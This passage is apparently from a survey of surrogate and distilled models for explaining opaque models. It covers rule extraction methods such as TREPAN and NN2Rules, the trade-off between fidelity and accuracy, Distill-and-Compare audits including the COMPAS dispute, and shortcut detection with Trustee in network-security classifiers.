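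This suggests that collecting more data on a poorly served group may not help much. Balagopalan and colleagues trained the tree surrogates on equal numbers from each group, and the gaps mostly remained. Training LIME's linear model a second time, with extra weight on the cases it got wrong, narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists a mismatch between explanation and model as one of three sources of unequal explanations. Another is that some groups may find an explanation's advice easier to act on, which no fidelity score would measure.

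### Equally faithful copies that disagree

A surrogate can have high fidelity for every group and still give the wrong reasons. The lender's teacher wrongly penalises people in the northern district. Suppose that phone type correctly indicates whether someone lives there for 98% of people instead of 80%. A surrogate that uses only job tenure and phone type then has a fidelity of 0.98 (in R²), although the teacher does not use phone type. A surrogate that uses tenure and district has a fidelity of 1. Few people would reject the first surrogate with a fidelity of 0.98, and those who relied on it would look for a prejudice against prepaid phones rather than against the northern district.

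The lender can distinguish the two surrogates by altering records, for example by moving each applicant to the other district without changing the phone. The phone surrogate's fidelity falls to about 0.25 on the altered records. But only 2% of real applicants have such a combination of phone and district, so this test conflicts with the advice to test surrogates on realistic inputs. A realistic sample, however, contains very few of the cases that would expose the wrong reason.

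Burger's third experiment measured how much explanations can vary at equal fidelity. The teachers were random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on six features of the census data. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted several local surrogates of the same forest, changing only the method of drawing nearby records. Some versions resampled complete real records, and others shuffled the values of some or all features among them. Across these versions, disagreement with the forest on separate test records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling changed which feature had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of explanations, while drawing a new sample by the original method changed it in 8%. LIME's own sampler changed it in 90%, but its disagreement was also much higher, at 0.0172.

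Trees have a similar problem, because a different question at the top changes everything below it. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) addresses this by using the teacher to label as many new records as the method needs. At each split, the program generates records, has the teacher label them, and estimates the chance that a fresh batch would lead to a different question. If the chance is too high, it generates more. The number of records can become very large when two questions are almost equally good. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many published trees of this kind may reflect the particular sample as much as the teacher. Their method makes a tree reproducible, but the tree can still use phone type where the teacher uses district.

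The choice of algorithm also affects the explanation a surrogate gives. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms for regional surrogates, which divide the inputs with a tree and fit a linear model in each leaf. In one simulation, the true rule depended on two numerical and two yes-or-no features. The four kinds of tree had similar numbers of leaves and nearly the same fidelity to a boosted ensemble. Two of the algorithms often split on the yes-or-no features, so a reader would see distinct subgroups, while the other two split almost entirely on the numerical ones. In a simpler simulation with four clear subgroups, the algorithms that found the subgroups needed only four leaves and also had the highest fidelity. Comparing the fidelity of surrogates of the same size can therefore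 sometimes identify the better explanation, at least when the underlying rule is simple.

A researcher can check an explanation directly only when the right answer is known. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Guidotti that met this condition, in which focusing on high fidelity proved misleading. Methods that produce rules missed some features in the true rule as the number of features grew, and methods that weight features overlooked relevant ones or weighted them incorrectly.

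### Same answers for different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared eleven language models from four families and measured agreement on answers separately from agreement on reasons. Researchers often study a model whose internals they can inspect, hoping to learn about one they can reach only through a company's interface. The surrogates in this study are stand-ins of this kind rather than distilled copies.

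The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. A large change means that the model's answer depended on that sentence. For every pair of models, they computed r², the squared correlation, between the two models' log-odds and between the changes. The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for the changes fell to 0.168.

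This can happen when two sentences in a passage each settle the question, because one model may rely on the first and another on the second. Both answer yes with equal confidence, but deleting the first sentence affects only one of them. Repeated measurements of the sentence effects agreed at 0.913 or better, so measurement noise is not the main cause of the low figure.

However, the comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates how much more the models agree on answers than on reasons. Two models that mostly answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the right answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, and this alone produces a strong correlation. When the questions are separated by correct answer, the median for answers is 0.498 for yes and 0.407 for no, while the median for reasons is 0.428 and 0.429. On questions both models got right, they agreed more on which sentences mattered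 (0.559 for yes and 0.508 for no) than on how confident to be (0.214 and 0.197). The study therefore shows that a high overall score for matching answers is poor evidence about reasons, because much of it can come from both models getting easy questions right, but it does not establish that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

Chlenski and colleagues also found a way to tell when a stand-in is informative. They used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of cases with the strongest support for the answer from a single sentence, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other cases and 29% for random guessing.

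A distilled surrogate has an advantage over these stand-ins because its developer can also train it on the teacher's outputs for altered inputs. The effect of deleting a sentence is the difference between the outputs for the full and shortened passages, so a surrogate that matches the teacher on both also matches the effect. A surrogate trained and tested only on complete passages may not match it.

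### Must an explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the problem is inherent in explaining one model with another. In her view, a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that cannot replace the original must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the people who receive it get a false account, and none of the recipients can rely on it because they cannot tell whether theirs is false.

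Rudin considers a second problem more important, which is that a copy may agree almost perfectly with the original model while using entirely different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear in its inputs. A linear model cannot fit a curved effect of age, and may attribute the part it misses to race because age and race are correlated. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through its correlation with the other features. Rudin does not claim to have shown this, and ProPublica's model could not settle it either, because the COMPAS formula is secret. Rudin would call such models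 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The first argument has a gap, because two models can give identical outputs for every input while only one of them is readable. For example, an ensemble of thousands of trees with one split each adds up exactly to a points table. Rudin says that in such a case the original was interpretable all along, but that does little to help people who have only the ensemble and don't know the table exists.

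Philosophers of science have objected to the other premise, that a false explanation is a bad one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely distort things on purpose and have never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a surrogate can serve as this kind of deliberate distortion, or idealisation. On this view, people can adequately understand an opaque model through a surrogate that is not perfectly faithful and computes its answers differently.

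The analogy is good, but most surrogates lack the known limits of a physical idealisation. Physicists who treat gas molecules as points without volume know that their results become unreliable at high pressure. A lender that publishes a single fidelity score doesn't show where its surrogate becomes unreliable. With separate scores for different regions and groups, a regulator could reasonably use the surrogate as a rough guide to the teacher. A refused applicant is in a weaker position, because an idealisation that is right about most people may be wrong about the decision the applicant wants explained.

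Rudin's objection does not apply to a student that replaces its teacher, and Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for trees. If a tree has replaced the teacher, its developer can reasonably present it as the explanation of a prediction, even if chance partly determined its splits. Anyone who wants to use the tree to learn how the teacher makes predictions needs to know at least that a second attempt would produce the same tree.

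## What did rule extraction teach about copying a model into rules?

Researchers began translating neural networks into readable rules in the late 1980s, but took about 15 years to distinguish surrogates, which explain a network, from students, which replace it. Gallant published the first extraction routine in 1988 to explain the conclusions of an expert system that stored its knowledge in a network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose such methods, many of them from the 1990s. Interest then declined, possibly because neural networks went out of fashion, but has revived in recent years.

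In rule extraction, the opaque model shapes the training data mainly through the labels, because the rules have to reproduce the network's predictions. The goal is to make the rules transparent, and none of the field's standard criteria concerns provenance.

### Opening the network or questioning it

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle gave the field its vocabulary in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). They sorted methods by how much each one uses the network's internal structure.

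Decompositional methods write a rule for each unit inthe network and then combine the rules. Suppose a unit adds 2 for a recent missed payment, 2 for heavy card use and 1 for a short credit history, and switches on when the total reaches 3. This unit is equivalent to the rule "any two of these three". Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an early method on problems from molecular biology and found that its rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that these methods assume every unit settles into one of a few distinct states after training. A unit that is often half on has no exact rule of this form.

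Pedagogical methods study only which outputs the network gives for which inputs, so they work on any opaque model, including one that outsiders can query but not inspect. Eclectic methods also examine the network's units, but produce rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. The categories are not sharply separated. For example, reviewers usually class Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, although it needs the network's weights to push ranges of values through the layers and test whether a proposed rule can hold.

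The survey also set out four criteria for judging extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity and accuracy are each measured as a percentage of test cases. Rules are consistent if extracting them again after a different training session gives the same classifications, and comprehensible if there are few of them with few conditions each. Because consistency compares only classifications, two trees with quite different splits could pass the test.

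### How TREPAN grows a tree

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented as a learning problem in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). The trained network, which they call an oracle, supplies the labels, so the learning program can get as many as it needs instead of being limited to a fixed set of recorded outcomes.

Suppose the lender has a network that approves or refuses loans. TREPAN first replaces the outcome in every training record with the network's decision. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf, and at each step it expands the leaf where it could gain the most fidelity, which it estimates as

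reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of applicants and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 10% and agrees on 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

An ordinary tree program would choose a question for that leaf using only the training records that reach it, and deep in a tree there may be very few. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN requires at least 1,000 cases. If only 12 of the lender's applicants reach the leaf, the program generates another 988 who satisfy all the conditions on the path and uses the network to label them. It then finds the single question that best separates approvals from refusals and tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time. The result can be a question such as "are at least two of these three true?", which would take several ordinary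 splits.

The program doesn't split a leaf if nearly all cases there are very likely to get the same decision. With the paper's settings, it collects labels until there is less than a 5% chance that fewer than 95% of cases belong to the majority class. About 50 to 60 cases in a row with the same label are enough. The program also stops when the tree has 15 questions.

TREPAN draws each feature of its invented applicants separately from the values in the training data, which amounts to assuming that the features are unrelated. In the earlier example, half of all applicants live in the northern district, but 80% of those with prepaid phones do. On the branch for prepaid phones, TREPAN would place only half of its invented applicants in the north. If the network refuses northerners on that branch and approves everyone else, refusals make up 80% of the real cases and 50% of the invented ones.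 A split chosen mostly from invented cases therefore reflects a population in which phone and district are unrelated. This assumption comes from neither the outcomes nor the network, and the finished tree doesn't show it. A later version of TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at individual branches, which recovers some of the missing relationships.

### How many errors the tree repeats

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from outcome labels.

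| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 83% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. They were also small, averaging about 9 to 12 questions, while C4.5 used 155 for the protein-coding data. The heart disease set has only 303 patients, so the large gain there fits the earlier argument that a teacher helps most when outcomes are scarce. The richer questions may also have contributed, although another program that used them with outcome labels reached only 74.6% accuracy.

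The last column follows from the other figures. With two classes, the tree and the network disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The share of cases that both get wrong is therefore

(network's error rate + tree's error rate − disagreement) / 2

For heart disease, the network and the tree were both wrong about (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9% of patients. The network was wrong about 15.5%, so the tree repeated about nine in ten of the network's errors.

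It would be a mistake to call all of these inherited. Some patients have every warning sign and a healthy heart, and a tree trained on outcomes would probably misjudge them too. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, provide the comparison that is missing here. They trained one tree on outcome labels and another on a small network's labels for the same records, then looked at the test cases the network got wrong. (They call the second tree TREPAN, but it uses no invented cases.)

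On census data about income, the tree trained on outcomes made the same error as the network in 83.4% of those cases, and the tree trained on the network's labels did so in 85.5%. On a survey of contraceptive use in Indonesia, the figures were 79.8% and 90.4%. The network's labels thus account for about 2 percentage points of the repeated errors in the first dataset and 11 in the second. On a third dataset, about nursery admissions, the two trees repeated equal shares of the network's errors. The fourth, about cars, seems to have had only 13 errors to compare. A tree that repeats most of a network's errors may therefore have learned few of them from the network's labels, and finding out how many requires a comparison with a model trained on outcomes.

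### Match the network or the truth

By 2004 researchers were routinely reporting both fidelity and accuracy. Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that the two can conflict. Let R(x) be the class that the rules give to a case x, N(x) the network's class and h(x) the correct one. Then

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

When the network gets a case wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they match the network and fidelity if they match the truth. Zhou had met this problem with an extraction algorithm that Zhou and two colleagues had published the year before. One setting produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced the reverse, and it was unclear which setting to recommend.

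Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on cases the network gets wrong. If the network is wrong on a share e of cases, the two can add up to at most 2 − e. For heart disease that limit is 184.5%, and TREPAN's tree reached 175.9%. The tree could have gained 4.3 percentage points on both measures by copying the network wherever the network was right. A developer with a very simple tree may therefore be able to improve both for some time before having to choose between them.

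Zhou says that which setting is better depends on the purpose. Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to explain how a trained network works. It produces a surrogate, which Zhou would judge by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility but not by accuracy. Rule extraction *using* neural networks uses the network as a tool to produce an accurate and readable model. This model is a student, and Zhou would drop fidelity instead of accuracy when evaluating it.

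A surrogate should reproduce the network's errors, but a student should not. Suppose the lender's network wrongly penalises the northern district. If the network stays in use, a points table that includes the penalty lets a regulator find it, and a more accurate table without the penalty would conceal it. If the table replaces the network, northern applicants will be refused loans because of the penalty. Rules that are more accurate than their network therefore suit a developer who wants a student, but as an explanation they misdescribe the network in the cases where it fails.

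Dropping fidelity for students has drawbacks that Zhou does not discuss. The previous section's estimate of how many of a tree's errors come from its teacher requires measuring how often the two agree. A developer who reports only a rule set's accuracy, consistency and size also has no reason to mention the teacher, so a reader would naturally assume that the rules were learned from outcomes.

In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) apply Zhou's distinction and find that related work on tree ensembles also compares rule sets by predictive performance and neglects fidelity. They measure both, and they separate external fidelity (the same predictions) from internal fidelity (the same reasons). A common test of internal fidelity ranks the features by importance in each model and checks how well the two rankings agree. Bonasera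 and Carrizosa add two measures designed for rules from tree ensembles.

### Copies that drive cars

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that Zhou's problem gets worse for agents. An agent makes a series of decisions, each affecting the situations it faces next, whereas a model that approves loans makes one decision per application. A program that steers a car is an agent, and so is one that resets a customer's credit limit every month, because the limit affects how much the customer owes a month later.

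There is usually no list of correct actions for measuring an agent's accuracy. The nearest equivalent is value, the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Researchers can measure fidelity, the copy's agreement with its teacher, by averaging over the situations the teacher encounters, those the copy encounters, or a chosen set of important ones. These measures differ because one unusual action can take the copy into a situation the teacher never encountered, and the next action can take it further away. If disagreements are independent, a copy that agrees with its teacher on 99.9% of decisions has a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once in 1,000 decisions.

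Bewley's clearest example comes from an earlier study with colleagues, in which decision trees copied programs that drive cars. The largest trees agreed with the original programs on more than 99.9% of test decisions, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. A plausible explanation is that the largest trees had fitted fine details of the situations the original programs encountered, and made nearly arbitrary decisions when they drifted into different situations. In another study Bewley discusses, a tree copied an agent that plays a Mario game. The tree's reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and doubling the tree's size by adding a seventh level didn't improve it.

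A developer who wants a student can deal with drift by letting the student act and recording what the teacher would do in each situation the student reaches. This makes the student a better agent and, according to Bewley, probably a less exact replica. The same procedure can be a problem when the developer wants a surrogate. Bewley cites a study by Bastani and colleagues that trained a tree this way and then analysed it to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. The proofs may not apply to the original agent if it encounters different situations from the tree.

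These trees were as readable as any other trees of their size. But reading a tree does not show which situations its actions will lead to, so even a fully transparent tree leaves out part of what someone would want to know before putting it in control.

### Exact copies and their size

If fidelity is exactly 100%, the copy has the network's accuracy and all of its errors, so there is no trade-off left to make. Lal and Mithal's program, NN2Rules, achieves this for small networks. It is a decompositional method and requires every feature to take its value from a fixed list, so numbers must first be grouped into bins. The most common unit in modern networks, the ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The whole network is therefore a single weighted sum for all inputs that switch on the same units, and the program can work out which combinations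 of features push that sum past the threshold.

Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let s be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After some simplification, the two hidden units are

u = max(0, 3r + s − 3)

v = max(0, r + s − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" if u + v is at least 1. Both units are zero unless r and s are both 1, so the network is equivalent to the rule "ripe if red and not small".

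Real data give much longer lists. For the census data, with nine features and a network of nine hidden units, NN2Rules needs 12,802 rules to cover everyone the network predicts to be a high earner. Listing every distinct high earner in the training data would take only 1,793 entries. The rule list is so long partly because the program processes features in a fixed order, which breaks broad rules into many narrow ones. A clerk could look up the one rule that fits a given person, but nobody could take in the whole list. If a lender used such a list to approve loans, a refused applicant would learn only that none of the 12,802 rules applied.

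Lal and Mithal also tried keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training record. This reduced the census list to 553 rules, with a fidelity of 99.2%. On the nursery data, it removed just 38 of 280 rules and left a fidelity of 98.5%, but the shorter list reproduced only 53% of the network's errors. That list would have been a poor guide for a regulator who wanted to know where the network goes wrong.

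For tree ensembles, Vidal and Schiffer (2020) developed an algorithm that finds the smallest single decision tree with the same prediction as the ensemble for every possible input. That tree can still be enormous. For example, an ensemble might have 21 trees that each test a different yes-or-no fact about an applicant, with the decision made by majority vote. A clerk could apply this rule by giving one point for each yes and approving at 11 points. But the smallest exact decision tree has 705,432 leaves, because it needs a separate leaf for every sequence of answers that settles the vote. TREPAN's format could express the same rule as one test, "are at least 11 of these 21 true?". Whether an opaque model has a readable exact copy therefore depends on the format as well as the model.

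Finding such a copy can also be hard. Zhou cites Golea's proof that extracting rules from a network is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Learning rules directly from data is often NP-hard too, so training a network first does not avoid the problem.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 trim an ensemble instead of rebuilding it as one tree. Vidal and Ferry describe one by Emine and colleagues (2025), in which a program looks for new tree weights that leave every decision unchanged, preferably with zero weight for most trees. Because the program cannot check every possible input, it finds weights that preserve the decisions on a limited list of inputs, searches for an input on which the trimmed and original ensembles disagree, adds that input to the list and tries again. When no such input exists, the two ensembles always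 make the same decision.

Two methods from 2026 relax this requirement to remove more trees. Yajima and Matsui require agreement only on inputs that resemble the real data. Akkerman and colleagues also exclude inputs on which the original ensemble has low confidence, and allow new trees that can each replace several old ones. Either guarantee is more informative than an average fidelity score because it specifies where the copy can be trusted. But the second guarantee probably doesn't cover applicants near the cutoff. A trimmed ensemble may also still have too many trees for anyone to read.

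An exact set of rules shows what the teacher predicts, but not whether those predictions are correct. NN2Rules matched the network for every woman in the contraception survey, but the network was right about only 64.7% of them, so the 2,064 extracted rules are wrong for more than a third of the women. An expert might notice an absurd rule, as has happened with other extracted rules, but identifying a plausible rule as wrong requires outcome labels. Only 134 of the rules apply to anyone in the training data. The other 1,930 cover combinations of answers that no woman in those data gave, so the data contain no outcomes to test them against.

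## Can a transparent copy expose what its teacher assumed?

Copying an opaque model into readable form can also reveal its assumptions. A lender may not know that its opaque model penalises the northern district until someone distils the model into a points table, where the penalty has its own line. On this argument, distillation is closer to auditing the opaque model than to laundering its assumptions. The opaque model still shapes the copy through the labels, but the reader wants to learn the opaque model's rule and find out which parts are wrong.

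The table alone cannot show whether such a penalty is justified. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) address this in *Distill-and-Compare* by training a second readable model on outcome labels and comparing the two models.

### Subtracting one model from another

The method suits outside auditors who cannot query the opaque model. They need a dataset with each person's score, later outcome, and at least some of the features. They train one readable model (the copy) to reproduce the scores and another to predict the outcomes, using the same features and records for both. Any difference between the two models should then come from their different labels.

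The copy and its twin are both additive models, so each feature contributes its own curve to the prediction. Tan and colleagues build the curves from short trees and can add a surface for a pair of features, such as age and gender. An auditor can subtract one additive model from another curve by curve, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. Where the copy's curve lies above the twin's, the teacher assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

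Under squared loss, the copy is Pm + Pb and the twin is Pm, so subtracting the twin from the copy leaves Pb, the inherited assumption. Tan and colleagues fit the twin with a different loss, so this holds only approximately for their models. For the lender's teacher, the copy adds 0.10 for the northern district, while the twin, given enough outcomes, adds roughly nothing.

The difference contains only errors simple enough for the copy to represent. If the teacher's errors cancel within each district and tenure group, as in the earlier example, two models without a surface for that pair of features will have matching curves, and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

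Scores and outcomes also come on different scales. Tan and colleagues first check whether the score rises in line with the log-odds of the outcome. A Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting did not, because the actual risk barely changed for scores below 350 and then climbed steeply. In such cases, they fit a rising curve that converts scores to log-odds and train the copy on the converted scores. The conversion also removes any error that is the same for everyone, such as a teacher adding 0.05 to each person's risk, so the comparison can expose only errors that differ between people.

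To allow for chance, Tan and colleagues split the data repeatedly, train both models on each split, and use the variation in the difference to calculate its 95% confidence interval. Each interval applies to only one point on a curve, so on a curve covering 50 ages, two or three intervals could exclude zero by chance. However, the method tends to overestimate the variation, which makes these false alarms less likely.

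### Tests with known answers

Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published points score for judging whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points if the officer saw a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. They used it to label 126,457 stops from 2012, each described by 40 features. The copy recovered these three weights and gave every other feature zero. This was an easy test, since the teacher was a points score and the data contained all its inputs.

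The Chicago score was a harder case. The police released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. A copy trained on all 16 gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which include race and sex. The twin used the other eight to predict shootings, so the copy did not ignore them just because they were uninformative.

Tan and colleagues then turned to Lending Club, whose formula they did not know. Among loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the copy than in the twin. They suggest that the company updated its model cautiously, with a lag. But the twin learned from defaults that happened after the company had scored the loans, so the gap may show only that the company did not foresee the crisis.

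An auditor using this method doesn't have to decide in advance which bias to look for. *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models* (Tan, 2018) gives an example from a German credit dataset. The readable model's error bars were far wider for German nationals than for foreigners, which led Tan to notice that the dataset listed only a handful of Germans.

### What the comparison found in COMPAS

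COMPAS is a secret formula for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, and ProPublica alleged that its scores depend on race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their reoffending over two years. Tan and colleagues used these data for their copy and its twin.

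The two models agreed on the effect of prior offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed about people over 70 and about 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the copy rated as low risk and the twin rated as the riskiest of the young. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70. The copy rated Black defendants as riskier than the outcomes warranted and white defendants as less risky. It also overestimated women's risk and underestimated men's.

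However, the copy was not very faithful. Its typical error was 2.01 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly over that scale, this would correspond to an R² of about 0.5, far below the insurance surrogate's 0.92. A random forest, which is much more flexible, did no better, at 2.02. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. These results suggest the copy lacked some of the information COMPAS uses.

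Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether a teacher uses information missing from the auditor's data. Suppose a lender's teacher uses income, which also predicts default, but the auditor's data do not include it. For an applicant with an unusually high income, the copy will mispredict the teacher's score and the twin will probably overestimate the risk of default. The two models' errors should therefore tend to be large for the same people. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and at most 0.03 for the other three scores.

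The test can detect only inputs that the teacher uses and that also predict the outcome. In the lender's case, the district has no effect on default. If the auditor's data omitted the district, the omission would cause errors in the copy but not in the twin, so the two models' errors would be uncorrelated. The test would miss the inputs an auditor should worry about most, those that change people's scores for no good reason.

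Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and gender in both models, whether or not the teacher uses them. Leaving out a protected feature only moves a bias in the labels onto correlated features, as with the lender's prepaid phones. They say the omission mainly benefits the model's owner, who can wrongly claim that the model is unbiased because it never used the feature.

A lender that makes decisions with a transparent copy will usually have to leave race out of it, so the table it uses lacks the column where bias would be easiest to see. To check for that bias, the lender would need a second copy that includes race and is used only for inspection. It would also have to know its applicants' race.

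### The dispute over the COMPAS formula

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) object to this use of approximations. They think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right kind of model, but call the analysis "not valid" because so many inputs are missing. The general score uses 26 questionnaire items besides age, and the public data contain only four. The missing items include all 12 on work and education and all ten on substance abuse. If age is related to the missing answers, the copy's age curve will include part of their effect.

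Rudin and colleagues instead look for the lowest score at each age. According to the company's guide, every input other than age and age at first arrest can only raise the score. People with no earlier arrests should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, and the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. The formula in the guide implies that this edge is a straight line, but in Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint it falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from then to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

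This puts the risk highest for the youngest defendants, whereas Tan and colleagues' copy gives 18- and 19-year-olds low risk. The missing questions could explain the conflict, for example if teenagers report fewer problems with drugs. Tan and colleagues suggested another explanation, that COMPAS may be too simple to capture how strongly very young age interacts with gender and the type of charge. The lower edge also depends on the assumption that, at most ages, at least one person has the lowest value on every scale, including the two for which there are no data. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check their result.

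They then subtracted the age effect and predicted the rest of the score with and without race. The best model's error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it, and they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. But even a real effect of race could reduce the average error this little. If race divided the defendants into two equal groups, a score gap of about 0.24 between otherwise similar people would produce the same reduction, and that gap is as large as the effect of being four years younger. The missing answers might also create such a gap even if the formula doesn't use race.

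Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, replied in a published commentary, which Rudin and colleagues quote in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe called the formula in its guide informal and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS does use age nonlinearly. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated their analysis with arrests, the link to criminal history, which they had previously found weak, became somewhat clearer.

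Missing inputs weaken claims about the formula more than claims about who gets too high a score. If women receive higher scores than their reoffending warrants, after allowing for the recorded features, that is true whichever questions produced the scores. The subtraction can show this even with a poor copy, as long as the intervals are narrow enough. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* similarly defends its regression as a search for a relationship between race and high scores, and reports that the racial gap remained after allowing for whether people reoffended. Rudin and colleagues' objection that the regression treats age as linear still applies to that result.

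An individual defendant needs the formula itself. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake in his COMPAS inputs. He could point to the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. A copy that is typically off by two points out of ten would not have helped him.

### Shortcuts in network-security models

An expert can sometimes recognise a bad assumption without a twin. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee, a program that distils an opaque model into a decision tree and keeps a few main branches. They applied it to published models that monitor network traffic, several of which had almost perfect reported accuracy.

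One was a neural network that distinguishes encrypted virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee produced a tree with three questions, each about a single byte, that matched the network's decision on every test case. Those bytes came from the headers at the start of each recording. Recordings of ordinary traffic included one header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different kinds of information in the two classes, and the tree was separating them by recording format.

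Jacobs and colleagues then altered those bytes in the VPN recordings. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every altered recording.

| Bytes altered | Share of each class recognised, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| The three in the tree | 95.6% |
| 32 to 63 | 86.1% |
| 0 to 63 | 75.7% |
| 0 to 127 | 55.5% |

The network could evidently use nearby bytes in place of the tree's three. When Jacobs and colleagues altered the first 128 bytes, it did little better than chance. The tree had therefore given an incomplete account of what the network relied on, despite copying it with perfect fidelity. It still led the researchers to a serious fault, because they went back and tested the network.

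In another case, a random forest appeared to detect Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending out the contents of its memory. The tree first split the traffic by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the timing of the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. They found that the attacking program in the dataset never closed its connections between messages, which inflated both features. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the forest detected none.

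Distill-and-Compare would probably have missed these faults. The labels were correct and the models matched them almost perfectly, so a copy and a twin trained on the same data would have learned the same shortcuts. Finding the faults required someone who knew what the bytes meant and how real attacks behave. Jacobs and colleagues say their method depends on such experts, and that a model is not trustworthy just because nobody has found a shortcut in it. They also warn that the few models they could reproduce are not representative of the field.

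Researchers still use Trustee for this purpose. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied it and SHAP to deep-learning intrusion detectors on two attack datasets. Fu (2026), in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, applied both methods to a detector for attacks on a car's internal network.

### Asthma and pneumonia

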